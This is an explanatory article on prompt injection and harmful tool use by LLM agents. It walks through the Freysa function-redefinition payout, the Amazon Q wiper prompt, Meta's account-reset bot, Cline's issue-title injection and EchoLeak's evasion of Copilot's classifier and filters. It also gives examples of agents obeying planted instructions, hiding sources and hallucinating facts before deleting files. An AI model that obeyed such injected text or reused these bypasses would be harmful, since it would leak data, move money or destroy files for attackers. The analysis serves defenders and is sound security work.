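# How prompt injection, hallucination and model error lead language models to harmful tool use

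## How a model's output becomes an action, and four ways it goes wrong

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can draft an email or write a command that deletes a file, but a person has to send the email or run the command. Developers increasingly connect the model to other software, such as a mailbox, a file system or a payment service, so that a program, rather than a person, carries out what the model writes. Coding assistants edit files and run commands this way, and office assistants read and send mail.

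A mistake in a model's output can become a deleted file or a sent payment, and it can get there in four ways. An attacker can write to the model directly (direct prompt injection) or leave text where the model will later read it (indirect prompt injection). Without an attacker, the model can present something false as real (hallucination) or make a wrong choice (model error). The damage may look the same in each case, because the same process turns the output into an action.

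### From text to action

Developers call each piece of software connected to the model a tool. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application around it. The developer gives each tool a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The model receives the schema but not the tool's code.

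Suppose a small company gives an assistant three tools for its shared folder: one lists files, one reads them and one deletes them. An employee has made a corrected copy of a spreadsheet of invoices and asks the assistant to delete the old one. The application first assembles the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads at each step. It contains the developer's instructions, the three schemas and the employee's request. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, it would look roughly like this:

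```
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "delete_file",
  "input": { "path": "/shared/invoices-2025.xlsx" }
}
```

The spreadsheet is untouched until the application extracts the name and the path and runs its own delete function. The application then writes a short result ("file deleted") and labels it with the call's identifier so that the two can be matched. It adds the call and the result to the context and sends the whole sequence back to the model, which produces another tool call or a final answer to the employee. An agent is a language model that runs in this loop until a task is done. In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own", and this is true of every tool call, including harmful ones. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers execute the call, and the developer's application usually sees it only after it has run.

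The application checks that a call is well formed. If a required argument is missing, the tool returns an error message, and Claude will try two or three times to correct the call before giving up. But a well-formed call that names the wrong file will go through unless the developer has written a further check.

Whatever a tool returns, whether a web page, an email or the contents of a file, enters the same context as the developer's instructions, even though a stranger may have written it. Anthropic's format even places the result in a message with the user's role, in a block that marks it as a tool result.

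### Instructions and data in one stream

The programmer Simon Willison named the resulting weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published experiments with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told it to ignore that request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain such tricks.

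Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. If a careless developer builds a website's query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL in place of a username and the database will run it. Developers were building applications on GPT-3 in much the same way, by joining their own instructions to whatever the user had typed.

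SQL injection has a good remedy in the parameterised query, where the developer sends the command and the visitor's input separately and the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. One reader pointed out that an OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, and that text in the data channel could still take it over. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre came to a similar view in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token and contains neither data nor instructions, so prompt injection may never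 have a complete fix.

Developers use software that wraps each part of the context in tags marking it as system instructions, user request, tool result and so on, and companies train their models to give these roles different authority. A model should treat a tool result as information, never as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well a model's internal activations reflect these tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to identify the tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the activations.

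They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The passages containing the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe's measure of "this is my reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text, so the style of the writing affected the score more than the tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was also higher when the probe showed more confusion about roles, rising from 2% at the lowest level of confusion to 70% at the highest.

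The results from Ye and colleagues suggest that models do represent the source of a passage, but infer it largely from features that the passage's writer controls. This qualifies Willison's (2025) claim that models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" once the text is in one piece. Models also don't obey everything they read. In one of the researchers' tests, ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on the weakest. The researchers suspect that models resist these commands because they recognise familiar attacks. If so, an unfamiliar attack may get through. This resistance gives developers some protection, but they can't rely on it to block every attack.

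### The confused deputy

In 1988, *The Confused Deputy*, by the software architect Norm Hardy, gave computer security a name for part of this problem. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, permission to write in the compiler's directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

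Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it to write in the directory, and could not keep the two apart. He also points out that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence, which can happen to much other software too. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

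An agent resembles that compiler. It has access granted by the developer and the user, and it acts on text from people neither of them has authorized. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and considers them worse than the classical kind, because engineers can fix the classical kind. Hardy could trace which file name came from the user, but a model's context combines everyone's instructions into one text, and the output doesn't show whose instructions the model followed. David C advises assuming that an attacker who reaches the model can do whatever its tools can do.

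The analogy has a limit, though. A confused deputy serves the wrong master, and in hallucination and model error no wrong master exists.

### The four causes

In direct prompt injection, an attacker tries to change what a model does by writing to it directly, in a place meant for the user's or developer's instructions. Goodside's experiments are the simplest example. An early public case came on 15 September 2022, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. People quickly found that they could make it post nonsense and threats. The bot could only post, so it did little harm beyond embarrassment.

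In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model will read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built on GPT-4. They showed that the attacker needs no access to the system. Until then, they noted, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer Bing Chat when a user had it read the page. An attacker could also send the text by email or leave it in a public code repository. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and called models "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems behind them.

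The paper also describes a user who copies a passage containing hidden instructions from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. Although the text arrives in the user's own message, as in direct injection, the case still belongs with indirect injection because the attacker wrote the text for someone else to deliver and the user is the victim.

Hallucination is output that presents something false or nonexistent as real. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes it in *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* as fabricated content that seems accurate. OWASP says models produce such content when they fill gaps in their training data with statistical patterns, and that people often fail to verify it before acting on it. An application that executes tool calls automatically may not verify it either.

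Model error is a wrong choice or inference with no attacker involved. It may come from weak ability, an unclear request or an assumption the model didn't check. It can be hard to tell apart from hallucination, because an unchecked assumption often leads to a false statement later. To distinguish them, it helps to ask whether the output rests on an invented fact, which a lookup would have exposed. If the model had the facts right but chose wrongly, a lookup would not have helped.

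Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although writers often use the word for both, a habit Willison (2024) complained about. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on the weblog maxime.sh, reproduces his distinction, in which prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the model's own safety filters. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has jailbroken it without using anyone else's access. A single attack can involve both methods. OWASP's earlier *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, whereas OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes it one form of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more helpful for understanding tool use because it depends on whose authority the attacker borrows.

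### One tool call, reached four ways

Return to the company with the shared folder, and suppose now that the invoice spreadsheet is its only copy.

The company also lets customers ask the assistant about their bills, but the developer's instructions reserve deletions for staff. In a direct injection, a customer with a large unpaid bill sends a message made to look like it came from the developer, and the model responds with the call to delete the spreadsheet.

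On another day, an employee asks the model to summarize a supplier's contract. The contract contains an instruction to any model that reads it, written in white type on a white background, so the employee sees only a blank margin. The file-reading tool returns the hidden text along with the rest, and the model's next output is the call to delete the spreadsheet. This injection is indirect, and the employee whose access it exploits has done nothing unusual.

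Hallucination can lead to a harmful tool call even when no attacker is involved. Suppose an employee is short of storage and asks the assistant to delete anything that already has a copy in the archive. The model lists the shared folder but never looks in the archive. It then hallucinates an archived copy of the invoice spreadsheet, writes that the copy exists, and calls the tool to delete the spreadsheet.

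Finally, an employee asks the assistant to "clear out the 2025 invoices", meaning that it should remove the paid entries from the sheet. The request can be read in two ways, and the model acts on the wrong one without asking, which is a model error. Nothing in the context is false, and nobody has planted anything in it.

In all four versions the application receives the call printed earlier, with the same function and path and no reason for the deletion. The application doesn't check the model's context or the world outside it before deleting the file, so it can't tell who wrote the sentence that led to the call, whether the archive has a copy, or what the employee meant by "clear out". An engineer with the full log could later find the customer's message or the hidden sentence, and in the third case could see that the model never listed the archive. In the fourth, the engineer might have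 to ask the employee. Someone with only the record of deleted files could not identify the cause.

### Excessive agency

All four causes result in harm through a tool call, so a description of the weakness there doesn't need to identify which one was responsible. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

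OWASP sorts the common triggers into two groups. The first is hallucination caused by a badly written but harmless prompt or a poorly performing model. The second is direct or indirect prompt injection, which can come from a malicious user, a compromised tool that the agent called earlier or, in multi-agent systems, a compromised peer agent. The first group doesn't separately list a competent model that misreads an ambiguous request, but OWASP's definition could include this case because it mentions ambiguous outputs.

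The triggers are only half of the account. OWASP locates the root cause in what the developer gave the system, under three headings:

- Excessive functionality: the agent needs to read documents, and the tool its developer chose can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only reads from a database connects through an account that can also insert, update and delete records.
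- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, defines the term more narrowly. It also attributes the danger to abilities that are too broad and poorly controlled, but it mainly describes an attacker tricking the model into using them. Two of the four deletions above happened without any hostile text, so a developer who reads only that page might wrongly conclude that an app with no exposure to such text is safe.

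Calling these the root cause is partly a judgement about where engineers can act. The hidden sentence in the contract did cause the second deletion in the ordinary sense. But if the assistant's only job had been to summarise contracts, it would not have needed a delete function, and without one the sentence would have done the company no harm. Hardy's compiler was also harmless until it gained a permission that most of its work did not require.

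Calling an agent's capabilities "excessive" assumes that its task requires less, but some tasks require dangerous capabilities. An assistant that frees up storage must be able to delete files and must have permission to do so in the folder that holds the spreadsheet. The developer can therefore cut little under the first two headings and has to limit the assistant's autonomy instead, by making it ask before it deletes. The employee would then be asked to approve deleting a file that the assistant says has a copy in the archive.

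## Direct injection: the Freysa payout and the Amazon Q extension

In November 2024, anyone who paid a fee could attempt a direct prompt injection on Freysa, an agent that held real money. Its developers presented it as a game in which players tried to persuade the agent to release a prize pool that its prompt forbade it to release. Eight months later, an outsider got a destructive instruction into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant. The Freysa attacker wrote in the place meant for the user, while the Amazon attacker wrote in the place meant for the developer, so the two attacks put different people at risk.

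### The Freysa game

The developers opened the game on 22 November. In the prompt, they warned the model that it would fail if it decided to send the money and that "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to $4,500. The prize grew with each failed attempt because 70% of every fee went into the pool.

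The model could call two functions. The `approveTransfer` function sent the pool to whoever had written the message and ended the game, while `rejectTransfer` turned the player down. Willison pointed out in *0xfreysa/agent* that the prompt and source code were public, so players could study both before they paid.

Some players posed as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. These players were asking the model to make an exception to its rule, and it refused. In the 482nd message, a player with the username p0pular.eth instead gave the model's two functions new meanings. The player first imitated the opening of a new terminal session, which The Decoder describes as a pretence of administrator access. The player then ordered the model to output only a tool call, which ruled out the written refusals that other players had received. Next, the player repeated that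 Freysa's task was to protect the pool, but said that `approveTransfer` was now for money coming in and `rejectTransfer` for money going out. Finally, the player offered to contribute $100.

Under those definitions, accepting a donation meant calling `approveTransfer`, so the model called it. The function's code hadn't changed, so it sent the player the whole pool. The Block valued the prize, which came from 482 messages by 195 players, at $47,316.05. The developers paid in ether, whose dollar price fluctuates, and Willison's estimate is nearer $45,000.

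The developers then ran a second game with a similar challenge and a maximum fee of $20. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that a player won it "in a similar way" and took $12,920.08.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the payment code

The winning message left Freysa's rule alone and even endorsed it. It changed the model's information about which function would break the rule. The model couldn't look inside `approveTransfer` to see where the money went. It had only two descriptions to go by, the developers' and the player's, and the player's came later and was more specific. A sterner rule would probably not have helped, because the model could have followed it to the letter and still made the call. (The log can't settle how much of the work the new definitions did, since the same message also told the model not to explain or refuse.)

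If the payment code had contained the rule and refused every transfer out of the pool, the money would have stayed where it was, even if the model had been just as confused. The code would have received a function name, a recipient and an amount, but not the player's message, so no redefinition in that message could have affected it.

Freysa's developers couldn't leave out the payment function, because they were selling a game that somebody had to be able to win. Their loss is therefore weak evidence of how often careful companies lose money this way. It is better evidence of how much protection a prompt gives when it is the only safeguard.

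Code can only enforce rules it can check, such as "never pay out" or "pay only these three suppliers". It can't enforce "refund a customer whose complaint is reasonable", because a person or a model has to judge the complaint, and a good liar could deceive either one. Code can still cap the refund, for example at $50.

### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add as an extension to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Toulas (2025) reported in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that the extension had nearly a million installs when a hacker with the alias lkmanka58 added unapproved code to its public repository on 13 July 2025. The hacker started by using an account with no standing in the project to submit a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

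The maintainers never approved the change. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an access token in the configuration of the system that builds the extension. The token had permissions it should not have had, and the hacker used it to commit the code directly. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon published on 17 July without knowing the code was there.

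When a programmer opened the extension, the code was supposed to call Q's command-line agent and give it an instruction. The agent was to return the computer to a near-factory state by deleting the user's files, then target the user's cloud account. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists the targets there as storage buckets, virtual servers and user identities. An agent that complied would have had whatever access the programmer had set up on that machine.

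AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing and changing anything in customers' environments. An Amazon spokesperson told Toulas's outlet, BleepingComputer, that the company had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". Toulas also mentions reports that the code did execute but caused no harm. Both accounts may be right, because Vulners' vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, describes injected code that starts with the extension but has no effect because of the error. The error may have been deliberate. Toulas calls the code a defective wiper that the hacker meant as a message, and 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* says the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

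If AWS is right, a fault in ordinary code happened to protect customers by stopping the instruction before it reached a model. The incident therefore doesn't show whether Q would have obeyed the instruction, or how easy the model was to fool.

Security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0 the next day. It also withdrew 1.84.0, which still contained the code, and told users to remove any copies. These measures closed the route into the release, but AWS announced no change to what the agent could delete or when it had to ask first. In October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) addressed separate findings that Q could run some commands without a person's confirmation.

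### When direct injection is a security problem

In both cases, the person who wrote the injected text stood to lose nothing. Freysa's winner took a prize pool that 194 other players had helped fill, though they had all paid to play on those terms. The Amazon Q hacker endangered programmers who had only accepted an update.

The Amazon case resembles indirect injection in that the text passed through a third party and the user was the target. But it would have reached the agent as an instruction from the agent's own software, not in a document or web page it was reading for a task. This makes the attack harder to defend against inside the model, because training a model to rank instructions by their source does little good when the attacker's text comes from a trusted source.

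When the attacker is the user, direct injection often harms nobody else. Someone who tricks a coding agent into wiping his own laptop loses only his own files. If the user could have done the same thing with his own access, without the agent, the injection has crossed no security boundary. It may still embarrass the company that runs the agent, as happened with the remote-work Twitter bot in 2022.

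If the user couldn't have taken the action himself, the agent has used authority on his behalf that he doesn't have, and has become what Hardy called a confused deputy. This happens when an agent controls other people's money, as Freysa did, or can read other customers' records. It also happens when the agent can do something the user can't, as with the customer who got the invoice spreadsheet deleted. The same message would have been only a nuisance if the assistant could open just that customer's own bills.

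The same model weakness can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so a developer can't tell whether a product is safe by testing the model alone.

### Deployed agents in 2026

Meta gave a support assistant this kind of power. In March 2026 it announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the ability to reset passwords, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported. Attackers opened a chat, named someone else's Instagram account and asked the assistant to link it to their own email address. The system then sent that address what they needed to reset the password. If the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, the attackers could take the account.

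According to a filing cited in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that this is an upper limit, because some resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora.

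Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the problem and promised to fix the check before restoring the tool.

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the Meta case hardly counted as prompt injection, and criticised Meta for letting a support bot hand over an account in one exchange. He has a point, since Meta's attackers only had to ask, whereas p0pular.eth had to redefine a function. If Meta's explanation is correct, a model much harder to deceive would have made no difference, because the code was supposed to compare the addresses. Users still got the bot to use a power they didn't have,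 and Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) likewise calls the bot a confused deputy.

Attackers have also taken money this way. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a Morse code prompt on the social network X to get two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The summary is AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable. OpenSea's *Set up an onchain agent* tells developers to set spending caps and a list of approved addresses before they put funds in an agent's wallet.

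Newer models refuse most attempts of this kind. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people competed for cash prizes by attacking a payment agent in a simulated bank. It then replayed them on 14 current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients, the models working alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550, and five of the models never did.

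Even an attack success rate of one in 550 can be dangerous, since Freysa refused 481 messages and then lost all its money to the next. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, and Uchibeke's may understate the models' vulnerability. Uchibeke replayed attacks that contestants had written for the contest's own agent, so nobody could adapt them to the models being tested, whereas Freysa's players could keep trying against the same target.

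Most of the successful attacks in Uchibeke's test also worked much like p0pular.eth's attack on Freysa. The attackers left the rule in place and supplied false information about whether a payment would break it. In 103 attempts, contestants had written a fake tool result into their own messages, so that the bank's verification tool seemed to have already approved the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed those conversations in full, they produced 111 of the 140 forbidden payments, across seven models. Uchibeke's company makes a check that compares each recipient with an approved list before the payment goes through. With that check in place, the same models made no forbidden payments in 69,297 trials. The check never read the conversation, so the fake approvals had no effect on it.

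## Indirect injection: the Cline release compromise and EchoLeak

An indirect injection, unlike the attacks on Freysa and Amazon Q, can start in anything an agent reads. The attack on Cline, which makes a coding assistant, probably started in the title of a bug report. It led to an unauthorised release in February 2026 that people downloaded about 4,000 times. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injection to start in an email. Researchers discovered it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack on a customer.

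### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline's developers keep its source code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public report of a bug or other problem. On 21 December 2025, they began using an agent to review each new issue first. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, started Claude on a temporary machine and pasted the issue's title into its prompt.

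According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), the developers allowed Claude to read, search, write and edit files, search the web and fetch pages, and run commands in a shell, a program that executes typed commands. They had also set the job to run for any GitHub user, not only for people with permission to change the project. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of the incident, concedes that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

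### From an issue title to a release

In an issue title written to look like a note about a broken tool, Khan asked the model to install a package before continuing its work. The package came from a copy of Cline's code that he controlled. Installing a package can run a setup script written by its author, so Khan's code ran before Claude had a chance to inspect it. He tried this on a mirror of the repository, using his own Anthropic account. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

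An ordinary restriction on the agent's tools would have stopped this attack. Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's shell access and its ability to write files, leaving it with file reading and the few GitHub commands needed to sort issues. An issue title could still have deceived the model, but the model could have done little worse than mishandle an issue.

Even with a shell, the attacker would have found little to steal on that machine. The job could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code, and the only secret directly exposed was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. But the attacker could affect other jobs through the cache, a store of files that jobs save so that later jobs needn't download them again. On GitHub, all jobs that run on a project's main branch share one cache, including jobs that don't need it. Code running in the sorting job could force out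 the genuine files and save altered ones under the same names. GitHub had made this easier a month earlier, when it began discarding old files as soon as a project exceeded its storage limit, rather than once a day.

One job that loaded files from the cache built Cline's nightly test version and held the credentials for publishing it. An altered file could therefore run in that job and copy the credentials. Keeping cached files out of any job that can publish software prevents this, though it makes the build slightly slower. Cline already did this for finished releases but not for the nightly version.

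The nightly job held three tokens (secret strings that a program uses to log in). Two were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute extensions for code editors, and one was for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, including Cline's command-line version. The tokens used to publish test versions could also publish the real product. The two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, where a token can be tied to a package, Cline used the same package for both. Anyone with the nightly tokens could therefore publish to all of Cline's users, and the company had recently celebrated five million installs. If Cline had used a separate publisher account and package name for test versions, a thief could have reached only the people who install those versions.

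When Khan published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing the tokens. It correctly replaced the two for the extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one kept working. Staff checked npm's management page, which didn't list the exposed token and showed no active ones. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed the message on, and on 11 February Cline replied that it had replaced everything. Trying to log in with the old token would have exposed the mistake in a minute, and Cline now requires such a test.

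At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. According to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the publisher changed a single file, adding a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer.

Requiring trusted publishing could also have stopped the release at this point. Under trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from the project's own automated job and attaches a record of where the package came from. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, says that Cline's earlier releases had come out this way, and Rizwan says that Cline now publishes to npm only this way. If both are right, Cline had adopted trusted publishing but had not disabled publishing with traditional tokens. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News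 (2026) that maintainers should disable token publishing once they have trusted publishing.

### Four thousand downloads

Likhith's company, StepSecurity, monitors npm, and its system flagged the release after 14 minutes because the usual record of origin was missing. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., nearly eight hours after the bad one. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version in that time. The number of affected machines may well be lower, since one automated build system can download the same package many times. Neither Cline nor StepSecurity has given a count of machines. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline's editor extensions, which use different publishing tokens, were unaffected.

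Likhith and Plate disagree on how much danger those users were in. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold for an attacker because it can run commands and keeps a background service running. Plate rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation neither set up nor started that service. His point answers much of Likhith's warning, and StepSecurity also sells protection against such releases. But the attacker chose a harmless payload, and could have used the same token to run a password-stealing program on the same machines.

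### What the evidence shows about the attacker

Khan demonstrated less than his article's title might suggest, and the public evidence about the actual attacker is incomplete. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Bargury (2026) searched an archive of public GitHub activity with the help of an AI tool and published the fullest reconstruction in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

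| Link in the chain | What Khan did | Evidence about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude run a stranger's code | Made it happen in a mirror of the repository | Bargury recovered a similar issue from 28 January, but shows no log of Claude's response |
| Altered files reach the nightly job through the cache | Described it for Cline, and had used the technique on other projects | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own public tool |
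| The publishing tokens leave the nightly job | Described it | The anonymous message of 10 February claimed working tokens |
| An unauthorised release goes out | Warned of it | Cline confirms that someone used the exposed npm token |

The account that opened the January issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's automation service. Its owner closed the issue about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Bargury thinks the owner copied the method from Khan's mirror, which was public while Khan was testing. He also suspects the owner was a bug hunter who meant no harm, because the same account had just been probing a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters.

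Bargury's theory fits the dates and he is highly confident in it, but he infers that the person who opened the issue in January also published the release in February. Rizwan calls the publisher only "a third party". The Hacker News overstates the evidence when it reports that Khan's chain "is exactly what happened". Khan was more careful about the altered cache, calling the sorting agent the most obvious way in but saying it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

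The dates also bear on whether Khan was right to publish. He reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email, and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. He received only a ticket number, so he went public after 39 days. The suspicious January issue was already 12 days old by then, so his article can't have given the attacker the idea, although his public mirror may have. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable". If it had removed the agent when Khan first reported the flaw, no agent would have read the suspicious issue.

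Cline's mistake was a common one. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a similar weakness in one of GitHub's own templates, which asks a model to summarise each new issue and then pastes the summary into a shell command. The model's text can therefore become part of a command, even though the model is only asked for a summary. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on automated build systems, identifies two settings that determine whether an injection can reach a credential: whether the job leaves a token in the agent's working folder, and which commands the agent may run. One configuration it tested, which like Cline's used Claude to sort issues, left a token in that folder, put no limit on commands and accepted issues from anyone.

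### EchoLeak: an email that could leak a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions about work by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open and adding what it finds to the model's context. The search includes mail from outside the company, so a stranger can get text into the context by sending the employee an email.

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs worked out how to use this to steal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they sent an email that contained instructions and touched on many everyday office subjects, so that Copilot's search would pick it up for many different questions. If an employee then asked about the rules on parental leave, for example, Copilot would find the email along with the company's real documents and follow the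 email's instructions to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of a picture in its answer.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. But to load a picture, a browser contacts the server named in the picture's address and sends it the rest of the address. If the address is the attacker's server followed by "merger-price-48-million", the browser requests a picture with that name from that server. No such picture exists, but the attacker can read the name in the server's log. The employee sees an answer with what looks like a broken image.

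An agent that can read private data and write an address that some program will load can therefore leak the data, even if its developer gave it no tool for sending data. A list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed this danger, because the harmful output was an ordinary answer, and the program that displayed the answer also acted on it.

Microsoft had safeguards against most of these steps, and Aim Labs got past each one:

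- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. Aim Labs phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing the same link.
- The browser would load pictures only from a list of approved domains. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the browser contacted Teams and Teams contacted the attacker.
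- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. The email asked for no mention of itself, and Copilot complied.

The classifier's task was the hardest, because an email asking a colleague to gather files can be genuine. The link filter and the approved list failed in more ordinary ways that engineers know how to fix. A filter can cover every form of link that the display program recognises, and an approved list should not include a service that forwards requests to addresses outside the list. Either fix would have stopped the automatic leak, even with the model fully deceived.

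Reddy and Gujral also propose separating outside email from internal documents, for example by wrapping the email in tags and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. They say that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone may not provide one, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can influence a model more than its tag does. Keeping outside email out of the context would be safer, but Copilot would then miss relevant messages from customers and suppliers.

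### No known victims

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains the official vulnerability record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" three days after publication.

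Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but nobody has reported an attacker using it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in the sense that it targeted a real product. The evidence that there were no victims comes mostly from Microsoft, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and outsiders can't examine the logs. Customers would also have had difficulty noticing an attack.

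"Zero-click" here means that the employee never has to open the email or click a link. The employee does still have to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email, but in a company where people use Copilot every day, an attacker could wait for that to happen.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards institute NIST scored it at 7.5. Much of the gap comes from their disagreement over whether the flaw lets an attacker affect something beyond the authority of the faulty component, as Microsoft decided it does and NIST decided it does not. NIST's answer may be understandable, because Copilot was authorized to read the files it leaked. But the attacker was not, and the flaw let the attacker use Copilot's access.

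### Harmless requests and legitimate access

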